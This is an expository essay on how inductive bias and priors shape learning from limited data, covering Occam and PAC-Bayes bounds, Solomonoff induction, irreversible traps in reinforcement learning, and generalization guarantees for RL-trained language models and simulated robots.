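# How inductive bias shapes what agents learn from limited data and whether they avoid traps

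## Inductive bias, limited data and mistakes that cannot be undone

Inductive bias is everything in a learner, apart from the data, that makes it prefer one generalisation over another when the data fit both. The term comes from machine learning, where the learner is usually a program trained on examples, but it also applies to people and animals that generalise from particular cases. A learner's inductive bias affects how many errors it makes before it finds the right pattern. If the learner also acts, as a robot or a game-playing program does, the bias affects how many attempts it needs and whether it takes an action with irreversible consequences.

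Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 8 with 16, because each number is twice the one before. A rule that alternately adds 2 and 4 also fits the three numbers, but gives 10. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026), a paper on generating new datasets from a history of old ones, includes another continuation, 7004, from the cubic formula $1165n^3 - 6989n^2 + 12814n - 6988$, which equals 2, 4 and 8 at $n = 1, 2, 3$. A longer list would rule out some of these rules, but any finite list can be matched by other formulas that differ on the next number, so the preference for 16 comes from the person.

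The obvious continuation of a sequence can also be wrong. Straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide its interior into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. With six points, the maximum is 31, not the 32 that doubling would give.

Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* defines a learner's inductive bias as the premises one must add to the data to turn the learner's outputs into valid deductions. Yudkowsky's blog post *Inductive Bias* illustrates this with a program that sees one white swan and predicts that every swan is white. The prediction does not follow from the data alone, but it does follow if one adds the premise "all swans are the same colour". That premise is a good one to hold if swans do share one colour.

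### Where the bias sits

*How to Shift Bias*, a paper on learners that change their own bias, lists several sources of bias: the language in which a learner expresses concepts, the procedure it uses to search through them, and the test it uses to decide whether a concept fits the data. Some biases are exclusive, meaning that the learner cannot consider certain concepts however much data it sees. Others are preferential, meaning that enough evidence can still lead the learner to adopt a concept it initially disfavoured.

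The most explicit form of inductive bias is a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses that the learner has before seeing the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a posterior, in which the probability of each hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data under that hypothesis.

In Yudkowsky's example, someone draws three balls from an urn of ten red and white balls without putting them back. All three are red. What is the chance that the next one is red?

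- A learner who knows that the urn started with five balls of each colour answers 2/7, because two of the seven remaining balls are red.
- A learner who believes that some unknown rate, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, governed the colour of each ball answers 4/5.
- A learner who believes that each ball had an independent 1/4 chance of being red answers 1/4, and would go on answering 1/4 after any run of draws.

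Before the first draw, the learner with the five-and-five urn and the learner with the unknown rate both give red a probability of one half. After seeing the same three balls, they revise that probability in opposite directions. So a prior determines both the learner's first guess and how it will respond to every sequence it might see. The learner with the 1/4 rate has a prior that prevents it from learning anything about the next ball. Yudkowsky concludes that a bias speeds up learning when it concentrates probability on sequences that actually occur, and otherwise slows learning or leads it in the wrong direction.

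Most modern learners have no explicit prior. Their bias comes partly from their architecture, the fixed layout of a neural network. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors all over an image, which amounts to assuming that a shape means much the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate, builds in less of this assumption. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) compared the two after training on datasets of different sizes. The convolutional networks did better with smaller datasets but levelled off sooner, and the transformers overtook them with larger ones. The built-in assumption helped when data were scarce, but was if anything a handicap once there were enough data for the transformers to learn the relevant patterns directly.

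*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) identifies both the model's design and the training procedure as sources of inductive bias. The training procedure matters because two runs with the same network and data can produce different functions if one stops earlier or starts from a different point.

A pretrained model has already learned from a large body of data when it meets a new task with only a few examples. What it learned earlier acts as a bias on the new task. Researchers cannot read this bias off a formula, so they have to infer it from the model's behaviour. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) does this by fitting the pretrained model to many small artificial datasets, all consistent with some postulated account of the world, and examining how it extrapolates from each. If a model trained on planetary orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics, for instance, its extrapolations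 should tend towards functions that obey Newton's laws.

### Two learners that agree in the limit

Theorems about learning give two kinds of guarantee. Finite-sample guarantees describe error or reward after a stated amount of data, while asymptotic guarantees describe behaviour only in the limit of infinite data or time. Asymptotic guarantees are weaker than they sound, as a small calculation shows.

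Suppose two learners predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time. Both consider only two hypotheses, that the source is a fair coin or that it always produces 1. The open-minded learner gives "always 1" a prior probability of 1/2, while the stubborn learner gives it $2^{-1000}$. The source in fact always produces 1.

Each further 1 doubles the odds of "always 1" against the coin. After ten symbols, the open-minded learner has odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the correct hypothesis, "always 1", and predicts accordingly. After 990 consecutive 1s, the stubborn learner still has odds of about 1,024 to 1 against it and gives the next 1 a probability barely above one half. Its odds reach even around the thousandth symbol, and by symbol 1,010 it is almost certain of the right answer. From then on, the two learners' predictions are practically indistinguishable.

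*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the general asymptotic theorem. If a learner mixes a countable list of hypotheses, each with positive weight, and the truth is on the list, then its forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. This holds however small the true hypothesis's weight is.

It does enter the finite-sample result that Sterkenburg sets beside this one. Score each forecast by its log loss, $-\log_2$ of the probability that the learner gave to the symbol that came up, so that a fifty-fifty forecast costs one bit and a confident correct one costs nearly nothing. Then on every finite sequence, however long or short,

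$$\text{(learner's total loss)} - \text{(total loss of hypothesis } i) \;\le\; -\log_2 w(i),$$

where $w(i)$ is the prior weight of hypothesis $i$. The proof takes one line. The learner's probability for a sequence is a weighted sum over hypotheses, so it is at least $w(i)$ times the probability that hypothesis $i$ gives, and taking logarithms yields the bound. For the open-minded learner the bound is 1 bit. For the stubborn learner it is 1,000 bits, and that learner really does lose about 999 of them over the first thousand symbols.

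Solomonoff induction is the best-known attempt at a prior broad enough to make the choice of prior unimportant. It is an idealised forecaster that mixes a vast class of hypotheses, roughly everything a computer program could generate, with weights that depend on a choice of reference computer. All versions converge when the source is computable, but Sterkenburg points out that switching between two reference computers can change the probability of any particular sequence by any ratio. Computers also cannot run Solomonoff's forecaster. Sterkenburg holds to the standard lesson that any learner a computer can run must carry restrictive assumptions, which suit some circumstances and fail in others.

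### Learners that act

So far the learner has only made forecasts. Reinforcement learning is the study of learners that act. An agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent then receives a reward, here a number between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of taking each action, based on what the agent has seen.

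To compare policies over an endless future one needs a way to add up rewards. Discounting multiplies the reward at step $n$ by $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines the utility of a history with rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ as

$$U = (1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^n r_n ,$$

where the factor in front keeps the total between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.999$ a reward a thousand steps away still counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The nearer $\gamma$ is to 1, the longer the agent's horizon.

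Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than a reference policy that started in the same situation. The reference is usually the best policy for that environment, which the agent cannot simply follow because it does not know the environment. Some regret is unavoidable, since finding out what works takes time. Theorists ask that total regret over $T$ steps grow more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per step goes to zero. With discounting as above, they ask that regret go to zero as $\gamma$ goes to 1.

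### Traps

Kosoy gives a two-state environment in which an agent can fail to meet this demand with a single action. The agent starts in a state where it receives reward 1 per step as long as it takes action $a$. If it ever takes action $b$, it moves permanently to another state, where the reward is 0 whatever it does.

An agent that tries $b$ at the outset, with $\gamma = 0.999$, has a regret of 0.999 out of a possible 1. If the bad state instead lasted only ten steps, the same experiment would lead to a regret of about 0.01, which would shrink toward zero as the horizon grew. In Kosoy's original environment, a longer horizon increases the regret because the agent spends more time without reward.

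A trap is a state, or an action leading to it, after which an agent cannot recover the long-run reward it has lost. The agent may still earn some reward in a trap, for example if it is stuck with 0.6 per step when 0.9 was once available. Undramatic actions can also lead to traps, although the standard examples are dramatic. For instance, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

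An agent with no prior knowledge cannot tell before it acts whether it is in this environment or one where $a$ and $b$ swap roles, so no algorithm can guarantee low regret in every environment. Both Kosoy and Plaut et al. respond by giving the agent a mentor it can ask.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that mistakes can be undone. Some results require that every state be reachable from every other, so the agent can always get back to where it was. Others rely on resets, in which the experimenter returns the environment to its starting state at intervals. The period between two resets is called an episode. A program learning a video game gets a reset whenever the game restarts, so losing ten thousand games wastes only time, but a surgical robot can injure a patient permanently.

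One can also assume traps away, less obviously, by changing what regret compares. Regret can be measured at every step by comparing only how well the agent does from its current state with the best that any policy could do from there. An agent in Kosoy's zero-reward state then incurs no regret, because every action there is equally worthless. Plaut and colleagues object to guarantees of this form for that reason. Kosoy objects more strongly that algorithms with episodic guarantees, if they cover a sufficiently general class of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they include a phase of trying actions at random. The reference policy in the definition of regret therefore has to start where the agent started and then follow its own course.

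### Learning traps

An agent can also keep losing reward even when it can undo every mistake. A forecaster sees the next symbol however good its forecast was, so even the stubborn learner received a correction at every step. But an agent gets feedback only about the actions it takes. Since its beliefs determine those actions, the data it has for revising its beliefs depends on what it already believes.

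An agent can play two slot machines. It knows that the old machine pays one coin half the time. The new machine pays one coin 80% of the time, but the agent starts by treating every payout rate for it as equally likely. It tries the new machine once and gets nothing, so its estimate for that machine falls to 1/3. If it always plays the machine with the higher estimate, it goes back to the old one forever and gives up an average of 0.3 coins per play. With a more optimistic prior, equivalent to having already seen two payouts from the new machine, its estimate after the same result would have been 3/5, and it would have tried the new machine again.

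Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, use the name learning trap for a stable false belief that survives extensive experience. The belief persists because it stops the learner from gathering the data that would correct it. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, give the example of someone who eats one awful slice of pizza with banana on it, concludes that fruit on pizza is always bad, and so never finds out whether pineapple is good. In one of their experiments, they showed participants evidence instead of letting them gather it. Children who saw the kind of evidence that adults tend to collect drew conclusions like those of adults, and adults who saw the children's kind of evidence learned like children. In that task, at least, the difference in what the two groups learned seems to have come largely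 from what they had chosen to try.

Traps and learning traps can cause the same loss of reward at every step, so reward alone does not distinguish them. A better test is to imagine telling the agent the whole truth about its environment at step 1,000. The slot-machine player would switch to the new machine and lose nothing further, but the agent in Kosoy's zero-reward state would still earn zero.

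The asymptotic theorem about forecasts does not protect against a learning trap, because it concerns only the sequence that the learner observes. The slot-machine player forecasts the old machine very well, but its forecast about the new machine stays wrong because none of its later observations bear on it. Without a mentor or some other source of information, the agent can correct that forecast only by taking the action it has been avoiding. This is risky for an agent that does not know its environment, since the action could lead into a trap it cannot escape.

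## How a prior limits the error after a finite sample

Suppose someone has 1,000 emails, each labeled as spam or not spam, and finds a rule that classifies 98% of them correctly. The rule may do worse on new emails, because the person picked it for its fit to these ones. How much worse it might do depends on how many other rules the person could have picked and on the prior, which is the weight each rule had before the person saw the emails.

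### The Occam bound

Take first a single rule $h$ that someone fixed before looking at any data. Its true error $L(h)$ is the probability that it misclassifies a new example, and its training error $\hat L(h)$ is the fraction of the $m$ training examples that it gets wrong. If all the examples, old and new, come independently from the same source, then Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

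$$\Pr\left[L(h) - \hat L(h) \ge t\right] \le e^{-2mt^2}.$$

With 1,000 examples, the training error understates the true error by 0.039 or more in at most 5% of samples.

The inequality no longer applies if the learner picks the rule after seeing the data. A rule that guesses labels at random has about one chance in a million of getting 20 labels in a row right, but among a million such rules, about one is expected to do so. A search for the best fit will find any such rule, even though its perfect record is due to chance. So the learner needs a margin that holds simultaneously for every rule it might pick.

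The union bound supplies one. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so one can divide a total failure probability $\delta$ among the rules. Let rule $h$ have the share $\delta P(h)$, where $P$ is the prior. Setting $e^{-2mt^2} = \delta P(h)$ and solving for $t$ gives that rule's margin. Since the prior probabilities sum to at most 1, the shares sum to at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore, every rule $h$ satisfies

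$$L(h) \;\le\; \hat L(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}} .$$

This is the Occam bound. It holds however the learner searched for its rule, provided the prior was fixed before the learner saw the data.

A prior can be defined by a code, with a rule whose description is $\ell$ bits long given prior probability $2^{-\ell}$. These probabilities sum to at most 1 if no description is the beginning of another. Then $\ln \frac{1}{P(h)}$ is about 0.69 times the description length. With $m = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a rule that takes 20 bits under one code and 2,000 bits under another has a margin of about 0.09 under the first code and 0.83 under the second. Reducing the second margin to 0.09 would take about 82,000 examples.

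These numbers are the limits that the guarantees place on the error. The rule is the same under both codes, so its true error is also the same, and could be 1%. The prior changes the true error only if it changes which rule the learner picks. The wide margin means that a good fit is weak evidence, because 2,000 bits can describe far more rules than there are ways to label 1,000 emails. Whatever the labels, some rule of that length could fit them. By contrast, only about a million rules can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, and whoever designs the code has to choose them in advance.

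### Counting a forecaster's mistakes

A mixture's extra log loss relative to a hypothesis is at most $-\log_2$ of that hypothesis's prior weight. This bound also limits how many wrong guesses Solomonoff's forecaster makes if it always guesses the symbol with the higher forecast probability. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit of loss, because the symbol that came up had probability at most one half. If a program generates the sequence $x$, the hypothesis that predicts exactly that program's output has no loss. When that hypothesis has prior weight $2^{-K(x)}$, where $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $x$, the forecaster's total loss is at most $K(x)$ bits, so it makes at most $K(x)$ wrong guesses, however long the sequence runs.

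This is also only an upper limit. The stubborn learner that gave "always 1" a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$ lost 999 bits over its first thousand symbols, but it would have made no wrong guesses, because its probability for 1 never fell below one half.

The length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it. A universal machine can run any other machine's programs if it first receives a suitable interpreter, so for two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ with

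$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c \quad \text{for every } x.$$

This is the invariance theorem, and $c$ is the length of the interpreter. Changing the machine therefore raises the limit on wrong guesses by at most a constant. Sterkenburg warns that the order of choices matters. For any two fixed machines, the complexities per symbol converge as a sequence grows, but if the sequence is chosen first, one can then pick two machines that make its complexities differ by any amount.

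A constant of 2,000 bits allows 1,000 wrong forecasts in a row. For any sequence of 1,000 symbols, one can build a prior that puts three quarters of its weight on sequences that depart from it at the first symbol, three quarters of the remainder on those that first depart at the second, and so on up to the thousandth. The remaining weight, $4^{-1000} = 2^{-2000}$, can go to an ordinary universal machine. The resulting prior is still universal, but at every step along the chosen sequence, three quarters of the surviving weight is on the wrong symbol, so the forecaster guesses wrong every time. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for those 1,000 symbols. Afterwards the forecaster does as well as the ordinary one, but an agent that acted on its forecasts might already have done something it could not undo.

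### No free lunch, and the case for simplicity

A learner cannot avoid this by having no preference at all. Suppose that there are $N$ possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and that all $2^N$ labellings are equally likely. The learner sees some of the labels and predicts another. Half of the labellings that agree with what it has seen give the new input a 0 and half give it a 1, so the prediction is right half the time whatever method the learner uses. This is a simple form of the no-free-lunch theorem. The Occam bound gives a consistent result. A uniform prior makes every labelling $N$ bits long, so if the sample is no larger than the number of inputs, the margin is at least 0.59, and the bound allows a higher error than tossing a coin would give. Sterkenburg notes that precise versions of the theorem depend on the learning problem and on what counts as success, and that some learners always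 succeed under a weak enough standard.

An argument that Sterkenburg takes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam reaches a similar conclusion without averaging. Given any forecaster that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence by running the forecaster at each step and choosing a symbol to which the forecaster gave a probability of at most one half. The forecaster loses at least one bit on every symbol and never improves. So every forecaster that a computer can run fails on some sequence that follows a definite rule.

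Goldblum and colleagues, among others, reply that the uniform average has little to do with real problems, because real data are compressible. Compressible labellings are rare. There are fewer than $2^{N-20}$ descriptions shorter than $N - 20$ bits, so fewer than one in a million of the $2^N$ labellings can have a description that saves more than 20 bits. The uniform average is therefore almost entirely over patternless labellings, on which no learner could do well. If nearly all the labels that people care about are compressible, a learner that favours short descriptions gains a good deal on them and has almost nothing to lose on the rest.

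This reply rests on a claim about the world, and critics have asked what supports it. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) raises this objection against explanations of why large neural networks generalise. Those explanations respond to a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, though the same networks had low error on new images when trained on the real labels. A set of functions that can fit random labels is too large for its size alone to give a useful guarantee. Many researchers therefore suppose that training favours the simpler of the functions that fit, and that simpler functions generalise better.

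Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that supports the second of these suppositions. The classical results are about sets of rules. If a set has limited capacity to fit arbitrary labels, training error is a good guide to true error for every rule in it. This guarantee holds even if a small set contains only complicated rules. Conversely, the curves $\sin \alpha x$ look simple because they have a single adjustable number, $\alpha$, but together they can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. Whether an individual rule is simple also depends on the code used to describe it, since a rule with a short description in one code can have a long one in another.

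The Occam bound gives a narrower margin of error to rules with shorter descriptions, but its proof uses only the fact that the prior probabilities sum to at most 1. A designer who made a page of arbitrary exceptions the first entry in the code would get the same narrow margin for that page. The bound therefore guarantees a low error when a rule given high prior probability also fits the data, but it doesn't establish whether rules that people find short to describe are likely to fit. Sterkenburg makes a related point about Solomonoff's forecaster, which converges on every computable sequence because its prior gives every computable hypothesis some positive weight. A forecaster whose prior favoured convoluted programs but still gave every hypothesis positive weight would converge too.

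Even without any assumption about the world, a learner has a reason to trade fit against description length. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the trade keeps a lucky fit from passing for a real pattern, whether or not the truth is simple. However, it does not make the resulting error low. If every rule that fits well is 2,000 bits long, then 1,000 examples give no useful guarantee, and the learner can only choose between a poor fit and an unsupported one. The compressibility claim therefore needs evidence, and that evidence is relative to a code. Programs in ordinary languages do shorten many real datasets, which is a decent reason to use such codes on similar data, but this may not hold in a new domain.

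### From single rules to distributions

A neural network with millions of finely adjustable weights has too many settings for the Occam bound to be much use on one of them, because any exact setting has a tiny prior probability. Often a great many nearby settings work equally well, though, and PAC-Bayes bounds take advantage of this. The learner chooses a distribution $\rho$ over settings after seeing the data, and the bound concerns the average error of a setting drawn from $\rho$. In place of $\ln \frac{1}{P(h)}$ comes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior $\mu$,

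$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}\left[\ln\frac{\rho(h)}{\mu(h)}\right],$$

which grows as $\rho$ concentrates on settings that the prior considered unlikely. If $\rho$ puts everything on one rule, the divergence is exactly $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$. Suppose instead that the prior is uniform over $2^{2000}$ settings and that $2^{1980}$ of them fit the data. Picking one of these and insisting on it takes 2,000 bits. Spreading $\rho$ evenly over all of them takes only 20, because the learner has narrowed the field by a factor of just $2^{20}$.

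Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, give a general form of the bound. For any number $\kappa > 0$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $\rho$ at once,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[L] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[\hat L] + \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\mu) + \ln\frac1\delta + \Psi\right).$$

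The term $\Psi$ measures how widely training error can fluctuate around true error. For independent examples and errors between 0 and 1, it is at most $\kappa^2/8m$, and the best choice of $\kappa$ then gives the Occam formula with the divergence in place of $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$. An agent's successive observations depend on one another, so the fluctuations are larger and $\Psi$ must be larger too.

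### A bound for language models trained by reinforcement

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies these ideas to language models that learn from automatically checked answers. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, for example by running unit tests on code, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. A bound is non-vacuous if it rules out some outcome that would otherwise be possible. Zhu and colleagues apply a stricter test to their bound, asking whether the guaranteed accuracy exceeds both that of random guessing and that of the model before this training.

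The problems are drawn at random, and the model's answers are also random. The distribution of answers changes with the model, so the answers provide no fixed source of randomness to average over. A language model scores every candidate for the next piece of text and samples according to the scores. A known trick gives the same probabilities by adding random noise from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each score and choosing the candidate with the highest total. The answer is then determined by the problem, the noise and the model, and the noise does not depend on the model.

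Hoeffding's inequality and the prior-weighted union bound now apply to both sources of chance. Let $R(h)$ be the expected reward on new problems of the model with update $h$, and $\hat R(h)$ its average reward over $m$ training problems with $n$ answers each. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all updates at once,

$$R(h) \;\ge\; \hat R(h) - \Delta\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2 + 2\ln C(h) + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}}{2m}} .$$

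Here $\Delta$ is the range of the reward, which is 1 if answers are either right or wrong, and $C(h)$ is the length in bits of the compressed update. The term $2\ln C(h)$ covers the extra bits a decoder needs to tell where the description ends.

A useful bound requires a very short update, which Zhu and colleagues produced in three stages. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, an openly available model with about four billion parameters, and trained a "teacher" version by ordinary reinforcement learning, but its update was far too large for the bound. They then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher by adjusting only 16 numbers in each of 249 places, or 3,984 in all. The student wrote its own answers, and the training used the teacher's probabilities to correct it at every piece of text. Finally, they rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the list. The students kept 84 to 97%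 of the teachers' performance, and their updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible.

Using a teacher does not invalidate the bound, because the bound depends only on the final update. The teacher also helped, since training the small set of numbers directly by reinforcement learning gave guarantees that were 15% lower on average. Even the smallest update of the standard kind was too long to give any useful bound on the four-billion-parameter model.

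The table gives the training problems and update lengths in the four domains. Each margin is the formula's value for $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 64$, plus about 0.02 because Zhu and colleagues estimated the average reward from 4,096 of the problems instead of all of them.

| Domain | Training problems | Length of update (bits) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.11 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.08 |
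| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.08 |
| Database queries (text-to-SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.06 |

These match the gaps of 6 to 11 percentage points that Zhu and colleagues report between the students' measured and guaranteed accuracy. The guarantees exceed the original model's accuracy by 9 to 51 points. The database task has the longest update but the narrowest margin, because it has about five times as many problems as the others. A separate calculation for that task used the training reward, which also penalises malformed answers. It gave a guarantee of 0.56, compared with scores of 0.04 for the original model and 0.64 for the student.

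Every update in the table fits into a kilobyte because the code's decoder already contains the pretrained model. The four billion parameters, the places where the student may adjust them and the random matrices that turn 16 numbers into a larger change all count as fixed in advance, so they add no bits. If the code also had to describe the parameters, at 16 bits each, the margin for programming would be about 236, and any margin above 1 is useless. The pretrained model is thus the larger part of the learner's inductive bias, but the bound takes it as given and measures only how much the model had to change.

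This is mathematically valid, since a prior may depend on anything except the sample. But several of the datasets are public, including the widely used MMLU test of general knowledge, and the pretraining data of a model from 2026 may include some of their questions. If so, the prior depends on the sample and the proof does not apply.

The result is also weaker as a practical guarantee than its novelty suggests. Someone who fixes a model first and then tests it on fresh problems needs no union bound, so the length of the update doesn't affect the margin. Zhu and colleagues use this method for problems from a different domain, where 4,096 problems with 64 answers each give a margin of about 0.024. By their listed settings, the teacher and the student each trained for 200 steps on 64 problems at a time, so together they used at most 25,600 of the 456,285 mathematics problems. A plain test on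 the rest of the training set, which was in effect unused, would have given a better guarantee than the 0.11 in the table. The bound is more interesting as evidence about learning, because a large gain in accuracy took fewer than 8,000 bits beyond what pretraining had already put in place.

The guarantee applies only while new problems come from the same source as the old ones. When Zhu and colleagues tested each student in the other three domains, nine of the twelve combinations still had guarantees above the original model's accuracy. The student trained on mathematics improved most elsewhere, with a gain of 25.9 points on general knowledge, while the one trained on database queries got worse at mathematics. The short update did not show whether a student would improve or get worse in a new domain, and finding out required labelled problems from that domain.

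### When observations depend on each other

An exam question does not depend on the answer to the previous one. A walking robot's position does depend on its last step, so a thousand consecutive observations may hold much less information than a thousand independent ones. Zitouni and colleagues account for this through the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the starting point to stop mattering. More exactly, let two copies of the process start in different states $x$ and $y$ and follow the same policy. The mixing time $\tau(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of steps after which the probabilities of any event differ between the copies by at most $\varepsilon$, whatever $x$ and $y$ were. Their theorem uses a normalised version,

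$$\tau_{\min} = \inf_{\varepsilon}\;\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2}\tau(\varepsilon) ,$$

where inf means the lowest value over all $\varepsilon$ from 0 up to but not including 1.

The data are $T$ separate runs of $H$ steps each, with rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and discount factor $\gamma$. If $\tau_{\min}$ is finite, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $\rho$ at once, the expected value of a policy drawn from $\rho$ is at least its estimated value minus

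$$R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\tau_{\min}\,S}{T}\left(\ln\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\mu)\right)} ,$$

where $S = 1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots+\gamma^{2(H-1)}$ is the sum of the squared discounts over one run.

Value here is the plain discounted sum of rewards, so with $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ it can reach 100. With 100 runs of 500 steps and $\delta = 0.1$, the margin is about 1.2 if $\rho$ equals the prior and $\tau_{\min} = 1$. A divergence of 100 raises it to 7.2, and a mixing time of 1,000 with no divergence raises it to about 36. Slow mixing can therefore widen the margin as much as a badly chosen prior. The formula still improves on earlier PAC-Bayes results for reinforcement learning, because its data requirement grows with the first power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ rather than the fourth. For $\gamma = 0.99$, that reduces the factor from 100 million to 100, ignoring constants.

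Zitouni and colleagues built the bound into PB-SAC, a variant of Soft Actor-Critic, which is a common method for training simulated robots. Every 20,000 steps, PB-SAC collects new runs, uses some of them to adjust $\rho$ to improve the bound, and calculates the bound on the rest. The prior moves gradually towards recent policies, which keeps the divergence small as the agent learns. The prior depends only on data collected before the new runs.

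The algorithm was tested on four tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator, in which jointed bodies (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d) learn to move forward. It performed competitively with ordinary Soft Actor-Critic. On HalfCheetah, the certified return became informative within the first 100,000 steps of a million-step run. It then rose with the measured return, and the gap between them widened when performance fluctuated. The certified return also followed performance on the other three bodies.

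These certificates depend on the mixing time, which is unknown for such a system. PB-SAC estimates it from how long rewards stay correlated, checks the estimate against other signals and keeps the largest value so far. An overestimate only makes the bound looser. On HalfCheetah, Zitouni and colleagues fixed the mixing time at values from 1 to 1,000 and found that the certificates remained meaningful even at 1,000. However, an underestimate produces a certificate that may be false, and this can't be detected from the certificate itself.

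### Resets and absorbing states

An absorbing state is one that an agent cannot leave, such as the zero-reward state that action $b$ leads to in Kosoy's two-state environment. Suppose a policy takes $b$ with probability $p$ at each step. After $t$ steps, an agent that began in the good state is still there with probability $(1-p)^t$, while one that began in the bad state cannot be there. Their probabilities of being in the good state therefore differ by $(1-p)^t$, which shrinks faster when the policy is more likely to take $b$.

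With $p = 0.5$, nearly every run is in the trap within ten steps, so the mixing time is short and the theorem gives a narrow margin around a very low value. With $p = 0.001$, the normalised mixing time is about 6,200, and applying the formula unchanged to the example of 100 runs would give a margin of about 91 out of 100. With $p = 0$, the policy is perfect, but the two copies never come together and the theorem gives no bound. Leaving out states that the policy cannot reach would fix this case, but it requires knowing those states in advance. Estimating the mixing time from rewards does not help either, because until a run enters the trap, every reward is 1 and the data show no sign of slow mixing.

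Resets keep the mixing time finite. If the experimenter starts a new run every 500 steps, the state 500 steps from now belongs to a different run and is independent of the present one. The normalised mixing time can then be at most $4 \times 500 = 2{,}000$, with or without a trap. The margin in the example falls to about 52, which is still wide but no longer hopeless. The bound now describes average reward per run, including runs that ended in the trap. In Hopper, for example, a fall ends the run and the simulator stands the body up again.

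The bound for language models also relies on resets, since each problem starts afresh. In the database task, the model could make up to five queries before it answered, and a bad first query could spoil only that answer. Zhu and colleagues extend their theorem to such exchanges as long as the environment's responses follow a fixed pattern, possibly with random noise. They exclude environments that change between training and use. The assumption would also fail if the model could delete tables and later questions relied on the same database, because one answer could then ruin many later ones.

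Both bounds therefore concern the average reward of a finished policy over repeated fresh starts. Neither limits how much the agent loses while it gathers the data. The safety certificate from Zitouni and colleagues concerns whether an estimate of performance is reliable, which they distinguish from whether the agent avoids obstacles.

Whether the environment is reset matters most for rare traps. Suppose a policy has completed 1,000 independent runs without entering a trap. With 95% confidence, its chance of entering one is below 0.3% per run. This is a small loss if someone resets the environment after every run. But if the agent must complete another 1,000 runs with no reset after a mistake, a chance of just under 0.3% per run gives it a 95% chance of ending in the trap.

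## Why training finds simple policies first

Researchers can estimate a neural network's implicit bias towards some of the functions that fit its data over others by repeatedly drawing its parameters at random and counting how often each function occurs. These frequencies form a prior over functions, which in standard networks strongly favours simple ones.

### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew random parameters ten billion times for a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output, and counted how often each function appeared. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Some functions appeared many times, although ten billion draws would almost certainly never repeat a function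 if all were equally likely. From the shape of the frequency curve, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

The frequent functions were simple. The researchers measured simplicity by writing a function's 128 outputs as a string and applying a Lempel–Ziv compression measure, which gives low scores to strings with repeated patterns. The probability of a function $f$ with complexity $K(f)$ was at most about $2^{-aK(f)+b}$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the network. Probability also correlated with other complexity measures, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for the function.

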